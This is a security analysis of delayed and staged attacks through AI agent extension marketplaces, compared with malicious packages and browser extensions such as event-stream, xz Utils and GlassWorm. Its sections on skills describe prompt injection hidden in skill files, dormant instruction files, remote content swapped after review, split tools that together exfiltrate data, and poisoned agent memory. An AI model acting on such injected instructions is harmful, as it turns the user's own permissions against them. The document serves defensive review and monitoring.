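# Staged and Delayed Attacks Through AI Agent Extension Marketplaces

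## What agent extensions are and what makes an attack staged or delayed

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, running commands and reading files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a typical example. According to the security firm SentinelOne, such agents read whole projects, plan multi-step changes, install other software and modify files with minimal human oversight.

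Extensions are add-ons that third parties write and publish to give agents new abilities. Users find them in marketplaces, which are public registries or catalogues similar to a phone's app store. Most extensions work as described, but a few are harmful, and some of these carry out delayed or staged attacks. In a delayed attack, the harmful behaviour begins some time after the extension is published, reviewed or installed. A staged attack is spread over several steps, files, tools or sessions, each of which may look harmless alone.

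### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

The simplest extension is a skill. Under the open Agent Skills standard, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. When the agent uses the skill, it loads the instructions into its context, the text the model uses to decide what to do next.

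An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It can also supply data and prompt templates, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* explains that a local server typically runs on the user's machine, while a remote one runs on the provider's infrastructure and the agent reaches it over HTTP. In July 2026, the project behind the standard dropped sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so each request is now independent and any running copy of a server can answer it. A test of a remote server therefore covers only whichever copy replies.

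Anthropic defines a plugin as a self-contained directory of components, such as skills, MCP servers and hooks. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set moments. Red Hat singles out those that run at the start of every session, before the user has typed anything.

The damage an extension can do depends on where its parts run. Red Hat warns that in Claude Code, every component of a plugin inherits all of the user's permissions. The same skill can be much less dangerous elsewhere. The security firm Pluto Security points out that the Claude API, Anthropic's service for developers, runs it in a sandbox (a closed environment). Anthropic described this sandbox in October 2025 as having no network access.

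| Part | Where it runs | Whose permissions it has |
|---|---|---|
| Skill instructions | In the agent's context | Whatever the agent may do |
| Script in a skill | The user's machine (Claude Code) or a closed container (Claude API) | The user's, or the container's |
| Hook | The user's machine | The user's |
| Local MCP server | The user's machine | The user's |
| Remote MCP server | Its operator's machine | The operator's, plus any account access the user grants |

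### The life of an ordinary extension

Tidy Minutes, a plugin invented for this example, turns rough meeting notes into minutes. It contains a skill, a script that puts dates into one format, a separate file of rules for board meetings, and a link to a remote MCP server that looks up colleagues' names.

The developer puts the plugin in a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and submits it to Anthropic's directory. As of December 2026, Anthropic checks that the developer's GitHub account can write to that repository. It also asks the developer what personal data the plugin handles and whether it sends data to other services. OpenAI runs a similar directory for ChatGPT and Codex. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a publisher must first verify an individual or business identity, and a plugin with hooks cannot enter the public directory.

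Anthropic then scans the newest commit (a saved state of the repository) for security problems and checks it against its directory rules. The version passes, fails, or waits for a human reviewer. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes, but under other settings, later versions that pass go live automatically. The remote server must be submitted separately. Anthropic calls the automated review in its plugin catalogue basic and says that there are limits to what it can review. It reserves an "Anthropic Verified" badge for plugins that have had further review. At OpenAI, the developer of a plugin with an MCP server gives the review team a test account, five cases in which the plugin should act, and three in which it should not. Because the developer writes these tests, they are better at showing that the plugin works than at showing what else it does.

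A marketplace listing often links to a plugin's code instead of containing a copy. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, a marketplace is a catalogue file that names each plugin and where to fetch it, and the catalogue and the plugin can be in different repositories. Anyone can host a marketplace. The required fields are a name, an owner and a list of plugins, so the owner decides whether anyone screens the entries.

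When a user installs Tidy Minutes, Claude Code can show what the plugin will add, including its skills, hooks and MCP servers. For some marketplaces, according to Anthropic, it shows only a notice that the components will be discovered at installation. Claude Code also installs any other plugins that this one depends on. The user accepts all of this with one click, and Pluto Security doubts that most users ever list what they have agreed to. After installation, Anthropic explains, Claude Code's manual mode still requires the agent to ask before it edits files or executes most commands, and the user can approve the action once or from then on. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also have third-party skills and plugins scanned whenever a member uploads or edits one. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the scan passes, warns about or blocks each one,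 but it doesn't cover MCP servers or anything that was in the organisation before scanning began.

The agent loads a skill in steps. At startup it reads only each skill's name and description, which Anthropic estimates at about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a user asks for meeting minutes, the agent opens SKILL.md. It opens the file of board-meeting rules only if the task calls for it, so it may never load that file for a user who doesn't need minutes of a board meeting. The agent runs the date script and sees the output, but the code itself never enters the context, so the model cannot notice anything odd in it.

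The written instructions deserve the same suspicion as the script. Once they are loaded, the model acts on them, and it can run commands. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct its model to use tools in ways that do not match the skill's stated purpose. Security specialists call such hidden or deceptive instructions prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells security scanners, and the percentages come from their own detectors. Whatever the exact percentages, a tool that looks for dangerous code has nothing to analyse in a paragraph of English, which is why Red Hat advises maintainers to read a skill file as they would read code running with full permissions.

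When the plugin is in use, its local parts act on the user's machine, and the name lookup goes to the developer's live server. Nobody reviews the plugin again at this stage.

Updates can reach an extension through its package or its remote server. For packages, Anthropic's directory scans new commits on a branch the developer chose and keeps serving the last published version until a new one is published. For users, Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off by default for third-party ones. Changes to a remote server do not wait for a new version to be published. OpenAI scans hosted servers daily and holds back new or changed tool definitions (the names, descriptions and input formats that the model sees) until they pass automated checks. But under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI keeps the tool definitions but no copy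 of the server's code, and changes to the server take effect before any scan can discover them.

A marketplace owner can limit attacks through the package route by pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact reviewed version, usually with a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint computed from the contents). Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that the Claude Code marketplace had neither central vetting nor pinning by hash. Anthropic's documentation describes both, but the pin is an optional field. When plugins are fetched from GitHub with no branch, tag or commit named, Anthropic states that the default branch applies, so Red Hat's concern holds for them.

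Removal is the least clear-cut stage. A user can disable or uninstall Tidy Minutes at any time. If the developer asks Anthropic to delist it, the change can take time to reach every app. People who already have the plugin stop getting updates but may keep their copy.

### How attacks use that life cycle

The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm. The examples here use a harmless stand-in, an unrequested drawing of a duck at the bottom of the minutes.

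In the simplest form of the attack, an extension changes after it has been approved. For example, the extension Tidy Minutes doesn't draw a duck when it passes review in March, but its June version does. This can happen without the original developer planning it. As Red Hat notes, anyone who installs a plugin trusts the developer's entire release pipeline, so an outsider who takes over the developer's account can supply the bad version.

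An extension's behavior can change even when its package doesn't, because some extensions fetch remote content, meaning instructions, data or code that they load when they run and that were not in the reviewed package. For example, a skill might send the agent to a web page for the current house style, and a month after approval the page's owner might add a line asking for ducks. The skill's version number and hash would stay the same. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues flagged dependencies of this general kind in 2.9% of the skills on the marketplace ClawHub and in 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Roughly 16 of the about 116 flagged skills were therefore confirmed malicious, which is enough to justify a closer look at any skill that fetches its instructions but not enough to refuse them all. A remote MCP server is the extreme case, because the reviewer can't see any of the program.

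A dormant payload, by contrast, is in the package from the first day but acts only when a particular condition, its trigger, is met. The date script might draw a duck only for meetings held on 29 February. The payload need not be code. The request for a duck could be in the file of board-meeting rules, which the agent will not read until somebody minutes a board meeting. A reviewer could find a dormant payload because it is already in the package, unlike one that arrives later in a new version or a replaced web page.

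Behaviour can also be divided among files or tools. For example, one tool saves a picture of a duck in a folder and another adds any picture it finds there to the minutes, so the duck appears in the minutes only when both tools are used. In a real attack, one tool might read private files and the other might send messages. Together they allow exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who is not entitled to it. The two tools may come from different publishers, in which case no single submission contains the attack. Anthropic cautions that a project's own configuration file does not show every MCP server a session can load, because plugins can add more, so even listing the tools takes some care.

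The last form uses memory, the notes that some agents keep from one session to the next. On Monday, the skill has the agent note that the team likes ducks. On Thursday, the agent adds a duck to a letter it is writing because of that note. Uninstalling the plugin on Tuesday would not necessarily have prevented this, because the note is stored in the agent's memory.

An attack can be delayed, staged, or both. A dormant script in a single file can be delayed without being staged, while two tools can complete a staged attack within a minute. Attacks through memory are usually both. In practice, these labels matter less than whether the harmful part existed when the extension was reviewed and, if so, whether it was in the package, in someone else's package, or on a server.

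### What a reviewer has to decide

A single-step evaluation judges an extension by examining one version, one component or one action at one moment. It can support one decision, whether to admit or refuse the extension. The evidence may come from reading the files or from detonation, running the extension in a closed test environment to see what it does.

Four decisions remain after an extension is admitted. The operator must choose whether to pin it to the version that passed, which guards against later packages but not against changes to remote content. Someone must also decide what will prompt a re-examination. A new version is an obvious occasion, but a web page can change without notice, so remote content may have to be re-examined on a schedule. The third decision is what to monitor while the extension is in use, since that may be when a trigger is first met and is when tools from different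 publishers first come together. Finally, the operator must decide when to withdraw an extension, and whether to hide only the listing or also remove installed copies. A slow response increases dwell time, the time between the start of malicious behaviour and either its discovery or its removal. Discovery and removal can be far apart when delisting leaves installed copies running.

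## What package registries recorded about dormant code

Programmers shared code through public registries long before agent marketplaces existed. npm holds packages for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and NuGet for Microsoft's .NET. A package can list other packages as dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically, so a developer who installs one package may receive dozens written by strangers. Attackers have exploited this for delayed and staged attacks since at least 2018, and investigators have reconstructed a few attacks almost day by day.

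### The event-stream handover

event-stream is an npm package for handling streams of data. In 2018 it had about 1.5 million downloads a week, and its author, Dominic Tarr, owned more than 400 packages. A stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to help. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), Tarr accepted and gave right9ctrl full publishing rights.

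The new maintainer, right9ctrl, started with harmless chores, such as adding examples. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* confirms that right9ctrl added a dependency called flatmap-stream in event-stream 3.3.6 on 9 September 2018. The dependency was also harmless until 5 October, when its version 0.1.1 introduced the payload. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* that event-stream accepted any compatible newer version of flatmap-stream. After that release, fresh installations of event-stream 3.3.6 therefore included the payload, although event-stream's own code had not changed.

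Neither package contained malicious code in September, so a reviewer who read both then would have found nothing. Reading the newest event-stream in October would not have helped either, because right9ctrl had removed the dependency on 16 September and released the result as version 4.0.0. Since this was a new major version, projects that accepted only compatible updates stayed on 3.3.6.

The attacker encrypted the payload with a phrase from Copay, a Bitcoin wallet application, so it stayed unreadable in every other project. In Copay, it acted only when the developers built a version for release, and it took private keys only from accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay's developers first said that no public version contained the code, but later confirmed to npm that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did. Snyk puts downloads of the malicious package at 8 million, nearly all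 by people the payload could not affect.

The attack was discovered because its payload used an outdated decryption function that produced a warning when it ran. On 29 October a developer reported the warning to nodemon, a different project that depended on event-stream. Another user suspected an attack on 20 November, 46 days after the harmful release, and npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the release. Snyk thinks the package would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning. Arvanitis and colleagues judge that conventional program analysis would likely have missed it.

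### Two years of trust at xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of open-source compression tools. It reaches most users through Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which repackage the maintainer's releases, so it is a slightly different case from an npm package. It is also the best record of how long an attacker will work to earn trust.

The dates come from research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch on 29 October 2021. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran xz as an unpaid hobby and was short of time and energy. During 2022, several correspondents complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. Their email addresses appeared almost nowhere else on the internet, and the correspondents were probably fake. By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and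 in March 2023 they published their first release. The first harmful release, 5.6.0, came on 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, by which time anyone scoring publishers by track record would have rated Jia Tan well.

The attack was staged as well as delayed. Jia Tan put most of the payload in the public repository, disguised as decompression test files. The part that activated it was only in the release archives, which distributions download. According to Tukaani, the xz project's site, Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both harmful releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The signatures were genuine, so checking them would have confirmed who made the archives but not whether they were safe.

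Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes a script that added the xz backdoor only while building a Debian or RPM package for one common type of Linux machine. Once installed, the code checked for signs that somebody was analysing it. If it found none, it waited for the attacker to connect through SSH, the standard system for remote logins, with a particular cryptographic key. According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), nobody has seen the attacker send a command this way, so their purpose is still unknown.

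Posting as andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Microsoft engineer Andres Freund recalled running small speed tests, wanting a quiet machine for them, and noticing that the SSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately. Freund looked into it, and then remembered an odd error message from an automated database test a few weeks earlier. Finding the backdoor, Freund wrote, "required a lot of coincidences." Slow logins are usually credited with exposing it, but Freund timed them only after becoming suspicious, measuring a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

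Freund privately told Debian and other distributions about the backdoor on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the harmful release, and went public the next day. By then, Debian's development versions and the Fedora 40 beta had included the backdoor. According to Schneier on Security, Freund discovered it weeks before it would have entered the main Debian and Red Hat releases.

### NuGet packages set for 2027 and 2028

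The NuGet attacker spent far less time gaining trust and waited far longer after publication. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages that one account published in 2023 and 2024. Pandya works for Socket, which sells tools for blocking such packages. The nine packages had 9,488 downloads in total. They worked as described, with about 20 lines of payload among thousands of lines of working code. The account also published three harmless packages.

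Most of the nine were database tools. After a fixed date, every database query has a one-in-five chance of crashing the application. The date is 8 August 2027 in one version of the payload and 29 November 2028 in the others. Pandya estimates that an online shop handling 100 queries a minute would crash after about three seconds.

Sharp7Extend, a package for controlling Siemens industrial equipment, causes random crashes that begin immediately and stop on 6 June 2028. A second payload waits 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts, long enough for a quick test to miss it, and then makes 80% of certain commands to the equipment fail silently.

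Socket reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025. They were still available when Pandya published the next day, and SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* later reported their removal. They had been on the registry for at least ten months and possibly for almost three years. Socket found the database packages 21 months before the first activation date, so their dwell time was zero when measured from the start of malicious behaviour.

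Pandya shows Socket's scanner flagging Sharp7Extend, which was already active and had a name copied from a well-known library. Pandya does not say whether the scanner also flagged the dormant database packages or whether researchers found them by going through the same account's uploads. Either way, a date written into the code is one of the easier triggers to find by reading it.

Pandya adds that by 2027 the developers who installed these packages would have changed jobs, and that tracing the crashes back to the packages would be nearly impossible. This seems too strong for a company that keeps its old dependency lists, but it is about right for one that does not. A marketplace operator could help by recording who installed which version.

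### How many malicious packages wait

These cases are famous because they are unusual, and most malware is much cruder. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) reports 20,481 known malware entries for npm and 8,966 for PyPI by early 2025.

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) analysed 174 malicious packages that attackers had published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for Ruby) between November 2015 and November 2019. Of these, 56% acted on installation, 43% when the program ran, and 1% when a developer ran the package's tests. In a separate count, 41% of the packages checked a condition before going further.

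That 41% is not the share of delayed attacks, because some of the conditions can be met immediately. For example, some packages checked the operating system, and one that looks for Windows can act at once on any Windows computer. Others checked whether an application was in live use or how much money a wallet held, which is much closer to event-stream. A closed test environment may fail to meet any of these conditions, so detonation could reveal no malicious behavior.

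The sample has other weaknesses. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code for only 174, because registries delete malware. Of those, 157 belonged to 21 groups with shared code or dependencies, so the percentages partly reflect the habits of a few prolific attackers.

Delayed execution is even rarer in newer samples. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (January 2026) covers 219 newly discovered PyPI packages. It classifies 94.4% as acting on installation and 4.2% as acting when another program imports them, which leaves about three packages that act later. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) drew 370 packages at random from a collection of about 9,500 malicious PyPI packages and labelled the suspicious code by hand. They found 86% of it in the installation script. They counted 70 conditional triggers, so at most 70 packages (19%) had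 one. The packages averaged 1.05 malicious files each, so attackers seldom split a payload between files.

Attackers' move away from waiting is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because part of the change comes from which registries the researchers studied. Ruby has no installation scripts of this kind, so every malicious RubyGems package in the 2020 sample acted at run time. Without RubyGems, the share of packages in that sample that acted on installation rises from 56% to about 71%.

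Detection tools also affect which malware gets recorded. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 tools on 6,420 malicious npm package versions. On average, the tools caught 51.7% of the malware that checks its environment, the worst result for any of the eight evasion techniques in the study. Somebody had already identified all of this malware. If scanners miss about half of one kind of malware, collections that rely on them will underrepresent it. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that current npm attacks often include dormant dependencies that activate only under specific conditions.

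There are two reasons to expect more delayed attacks in agent marketplaces than in these samples. First, Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the npm malware used no evasion at all, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. Marketplaces should scan every submission, but doing so gives attackers a reason to delay. Second, a plain skill has no installation script to run, so in this respect RubyGems is a better comparison than PyPI.

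### How long malicious packages stay available

Published durations are hard to compare because sources measure between different events. PyPI's review of the year (2025) counts from when someone reports a package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts from upload for two popular packages, LiteLLM and telnyx, to which attackers had added code that stole passwords and keys. *CHASE* (2026) gives the dates for a much less prominent package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service.

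| Packages | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 packages, 2015–2019 (Ohm and colleagues) | Publication | Public report | Mean 209 days, median 67, maximum 1,216 |
| Amazon credential stealer (*CHASE*) | First on PyPI, March 2021 | Discovery, November 2024 | About 44 months |
| More than 2,000 malware reports, 2025 (PyPI) | Report | PyPI deals with it | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24, maximum 4 days |
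| LiteLLM, 2026 (PyPI) | Upload | Quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx, 2026 (PyPI) | Upload | Quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Registries have become faster at removing reported malware. PyPI (2024) reported that the time such malware stayed online fell from months and days to hours and minutes, although this excluded nights and weekends. But the 2025 figures measure how quickly PyPI's staff respond to reports. A package that sat on the registry for three years would count as one hour if PyPI removed it an hour after the first report.

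The LiteLLM malware was also easy to notice because it ran on installation, in a package with 15 to 20 million installations a week. PyPI received 13 reports from users, but the harmful versions still had more than 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours. If the same code had stayed dormant for a month, users would have had no malicious behavior to report during that time.

Attackers who steal access may have less reason to wait than attackers who earn it, since the real maintainer could notice the theft at any time. The LiteLLM and telnyx attacks both began with a stolen credential. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 such incidents on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026, with 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. By contrast, right9ctrl and Jia Tan received publishing rights from the maintainers and could choose when to attack.

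Packages with the longest delays are the most likely to be missing from the average, because a delay can't be measured until the package is discovered. Ohm and colleagues last updated their collection in January 2020, so it could not include a 2019 package discovered in 2021. The true average for packages of that period is therefore higher than 209 days, perhaps much higher. The median of 67 days is a better guide to a typical discovered case, but it also omits packages that had not yet been discovered.

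### Which discoveries came from checking and which from luck

The people who found event-stream's payload and the xz backdoor were not looking for malware. Event-stream's payload used an outdated function that triggered a warning, and Andres Freund noticed the xz backdoor during a speed test. A more careful attacker would have avoided the warning, and Freund might have missed the backdoor if he had run the test on another machine.

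Other discoveries depended more on organised effort. Socket, whose business is searching registries, found the NuGet packages before most of them had done anything. PyPI received the warnings about LiteLLM through its reporting button, and it automatically quarantined telnyx in response to reports from a group of trusted researchers.

Attackers sometimes help expose their own packages. Ohm and colleagues describe a PyPI package, jeilyfish, that contained code to download a key-stealing script and went undetected for almost a year. Somebody then published a second package, which had no malicious code of its own but depended on jeilyfish, and both were gone within two weeks.

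It is hard to believe that accidents would expose every dormant payload, so the two found this way imply that others remain hidden. If each payload had a one-in-five chance of being found by accident, two finds would suggest about ten payloads, eight of them still hidden. If the chance were one in two, about two would still be hidden. Nobody knows the real probability, and two cases are far too few to estimate it, so this arithmetic cannot give a count.

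There is reason to think the number is small among the most popular packages. An operation like xz takes years of work, so few attackers would attempt one. Popular packages also have many users who might notice a problem, which is why Guo and colleagues treat them as the least likely to contain undiscovered malware. Both event-stream and xz were discovered less than two months after the harmful release. Neither argument applies well to an obscure package or an agent extension with a few hundred users. The Amazon credential stealer, for example, had only 37,100 downloads in almost four years.

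In both the event-stream and xz attacks, people saw a symptom about three weeks before anyone understood it. The event-stream warning appeared 22 days before anyone first suspected an attack. Red Hat's distributions began to show memory errors from xz on 4 March 2024, 24 days before Freund's report, and Jia Tan released a revised backdoor under the pretence of fixing them. To make such lucky discoveries more likely, an operator should ensure that someone responsible for security sees reports of odd behaviour, even when they look like ordinary bugs, and should not leave it to the extension's developer to explain them away.

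In the event-stream case, the flatmap-stream files on GitHub looked innocent and the payload was only in the npm package, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. An automatic comparison of the two would have shown the extra code on the day of its release, so finding it would not have depended on luck. For xz, the same comparison would have given a weaker warning because, according to research!rsc, release archives routinely contain generated files that are not in the repository. A marketplace that takes an extension straight from its public repository avoids this mismatch for the extension's own files, but not for packages the extension installs from npm or PyPI.

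## What browser, editor and app stores recorded about extensions that turned malicious

Stores for phone apps, browser extensions and code-editor extensions resemble agent marketplaces more closely than npm or PyPI do. Updates usually install automatically, so a publisher can replace the code on thousands of machines overnight. Permissions also carry over from one version to the next, so someone who let an extension read every web page in 2019 was probably still letting it do so in 2024, even if its code had changed. Apple and Google also review releases before publishing them, so their stores provide examples of attacks that got past a reviewer.

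In *Jekyll on iOS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013) describe an app that passed Apple's App Store review. Once the app was on a phone, the researchers remotely made it carry out malicious actions, according to 9to5Mac's *Security researchers sneak malware past Apple's App Store review*. They withdrew the app after checking that nobody else had downloaded it, and Virus Bulletin's *Greetz from academe* (2014) adds that they told Apple about the attack months before publishing. The experiment shows that an approved app can later turn malicious, but not how often real attackers exploit this.

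### ShadyPanda's years of good behaviour

In December 2025, the security firm Koi described a group of browser extensions that had stayed harmless longer than any package in the previous section. Koi attributes them to one attacker, which it calls ShadyPanda.

Five extensions for Chrome and Microsoft Edge worked as advertised for years. The publisher uploaded three of them in 2018 and 2019, including Clean Master, a tool for clearing the browser's cache. They earned "Featured" and "Verified" badges. In mid-2024, when the five had more than 300,000 installs in total, the publisher released an update that browsers installed automatically. It made each browser fetch new code from the attacker's server every hour and run it. Koi saw this code collect browsing histories and send them out.

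The harmful versions stayed in the stores for well over a year, until shortly before Koi's report. Koi says it linked the extensions by their similar code and shared servers, but doesn't say how it first noticed them. It also says that the same attacker's earlier extensions, which turned harmful sooner, lasted only weeks or months before someone reported them. If Koi is right that one attacker was behind all of these, waiting helped the attacker keep harmful versions in the stores much longer.

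News reports often gave a larger figure of 4.3 million users. About 4 million of those installs belong to five other Edge extensions, and Koi calls only two of the five comprehensive spyware. The largest, WeTab, had 3 million installs. Its publisher issued a public denial, saying that internal checks had found no backdoor or malicious behaviour, but gave Information Age nothing that would settle the matter. Koi does not describe an update that made WeTab malicious, so 300,000 is the better figure for the delayed attack.

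Koi concludes that companies need software that monitors extensions after installation, and it sells such software. Its attributions also deserve some caution. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) reports that the videoconferencing company MeetingTV sued Koi over a different report from the same month, and that Koi withdrew one internet domain from that report for lack of evidence. How the five extensions behaved is a separate question from who owned them. SecurityWeek's *Chrome, Edge Extensions Caught Tracking Users, Creating Backdoors* reports that Google confirmed the malicious extensions were no longer in its store, and that Microsoft said it had removed all those identified as malicious. Microsoft added that nobody had notified it.

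### Cyberhaven's stolen publishing access

Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that stops employees from leaking company data. On 24 December 2024, an employee followed a link in a phishing email and authorised an application that could publish to the Chrome Web Store on the company's behalf. Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the employee had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but that the authorisation never prompted for a second factor.

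The attacker added malicious code to a clean copy of the extension and uploaded it as version 24.10.4. Google's reviewers checked this update and approved it, although Koi claims that marketplaces review extensions when they are new and do not monitor them afterwards.

*Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) reports that the malicious code became active at 01:32 UTC on 25 December and that Cyberhaven's security team detected it at 23:54, 22 hours 22 minutes later. The team removed the package from the store within an hour, but the code remained active until 02:50 on 26 December, at least 1 hour 56 minutes after the removal. Browsers with the bad version probably kept running it until they updated again.

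The payload stole account information only when a logged-in user visited Facebook. A reviewer who ran the extension without a Facebook account would probably have seen no theft, but the extension would still have contacted the attacker's server for its settings.

Cyberhaven says that the bad version reached a portion of its customers. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy it hired to investigate, identified more than 30 other extensions that the same campaign may have compromised. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) says these had over 2.6 million users combined. That figure is an upper limit on the number of victims, because only browsers that updated while a bad version was available would have received it. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) traces the campaign back over several months, so the attackers were patient even though each victim's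 exposure could be short.

### GlassWorm keeps returning to Open VSX

Open VSX, run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation, is a registry of extensions for code editors compatible with Microsoft's VS Code. In October 2025, attackers used it to spread GlassWorm, malware that steals developers' passwords and publishing credentials. Truesec's *GlassWorm* reports that seven extensions with 35,800 total downloads were compromised on 17 October, and that ten extensions were still distributing the malware two days later.

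According to Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the attackers used some of the publishing tokens (secret strings that let software publish on a developer's behalf) that developers had accidentally exposed, so they did not need to earn anyone's trust. The foundation disputes the description of GlassWorm as a "worm", because it did not spread by itself, and says that bots inflated the download count. It removed the known malicious extensions after outside researchers reported them, and declared the incident closed on 21 October.

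The campaign continued in early 2026, when attackers pushed harmful updates to four extensions through an established publisher's account. SecurityWeek reports that the malicious code avoided computers with Russian language settings, so a test on such a machine would not have detected it.

In March, Socket reported at least 72 more malicious extensions since 31 January. Some looked harmless and independent at first, but a later update made them install a separate malicious extension, according to The Hacker News (2026). right9ctrl did something similar with event-stream. In both cases, a reviewer who reads only the original package's own code will miss the attack because the malicious code is in a separate package.

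SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Open VSX Extension Clones Linked to GlassWorm Malware* describes more than 70 clones of existing extensions that appeared in April 2026 and were probably "sleepers", published harmless so that a later update could make them malicious. At least six of the 73 had already received such an update by the time Socket reported them, according to VPNCentral's *73 Open VSX Sleeper Extensions Linked to GlassWorm Activate New Malware Campaign*. Calling the other 67 sleepers is a prediction based on their resemblance to those six. The prediction seems reasonable, and an operator can refuse a counterfeit extension without waiting to see whether it turns malicious.

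GlassWorm was still active in autumn 2026. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) links it to two malicious colour themes with thousands of installs across Open VSX and Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace. Boychenko works for Socket, which also made the March and April discoveries, so the view that these incidents form one campaign depends heavily on one vendor's research.

| Attack | Reach | Clean period | Dwell time | Discovered by |
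|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | Over 300,000 installs | About five years for Clean Master | Well over a year, from harmful update to removal | Koi |
| Cyberhaven | Part of its customer base | None planned; the attacker altered a genuine extension | 22 hours 22 minutes, from activation to discovery | Cyberhaven's security team |
| GlassWorm, October 2025 | At most 35,800 downloads | None planned; the attackers used leaked tokens | About 4 days, from first compromise to the registry's all-clear | Outside researchers, including Koi |
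| GlassWorm clones, April 2026 | Unknown | Weeks at most | Unknown | Socket |

The attackers who took over someone else's extension acted at once, while the publisher who owned the extensions waited for years. The same pattern appears in the package registries, where attackers who took over a package also had less reason to wait.

Editor stores now also distribute AI agents. On 30 October 2026, the code editor Cursor removed a malicious version of the Claude Code extension from its marketplace, according to Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the malicious version gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a remote connection to it.

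### How long harmful extensions last in the Chrome Web Store

*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) is a better guide than famous cases to how long a typical bad extension survives. It measured the time from when a publisher released a version that broke the Chrome store's rules to when the extension left the store. The median was 581 days. Among extensions that Google had taken down, 59% had lasted more than a year, 23 extensions had lasted more than a decade, and at most 13% had gone within a month.

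The median comes from a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts an extension still in the store as having survived at least until the day of the study, instead of leaving it out. This partly corrects the bias in the package averages, which could include only packages that someone had already found. It cannot correct for extensions that nobody has recognised as breaking the rules. Many of the violations may also be milder than theft, so the 581-day median does not measure how long malware stays in the store.

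*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that only about 60% of all extensions stay in the store for a year, almost the same as the 59% for extensions that broke the rules. The two studies cover different extensions and measure from different starting points, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, it suggests that breaking the rules did not shorten an extension's time in the store by much. Hsu and colleagues also estimate that harmful or vulnerable extensions affected almost 350 million users. That figure includes people whose extension only had a security flaw, so it is not a count of victims.

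### Reviewing updates as well as first submissions

Open VSX used to publish extensions first and deal with problems when someone reported them. *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* (Eclipse Foundation) argues that this leaves a growing window in which users are exposed. The foundation therefore planned to check extensions before publication, as Microsoft already did for its Visual Studio Marketplace. The checks were to run without blocking anything in February 2026, with enforcement from March. Microsoft also rescans each new package shortly after publication and the whole catalogue periodically, according to The Hacker News (2026).

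The April clones arrived after that date. Their first versions contained little malicious code for a scan to find, so stopping them depended on recognising them as counterfeits or catching the later update. In August, *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another 77 counterfeits, 19 of which collected identity information from code repositories and automated build systems. These are only the extensions that got through, so a fair assessment of the new checks would also need the number they blocked.

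All 77 extensions contacted the same domain. One extension contacting an unfamiliar domain is unremarkable, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for 77 supposedly unrelated extensions to contact the same one. An operator can look for shared domains by comparing new submissions with each other and with the existing catalogue. Scanning one package at a time does not include this comparison.

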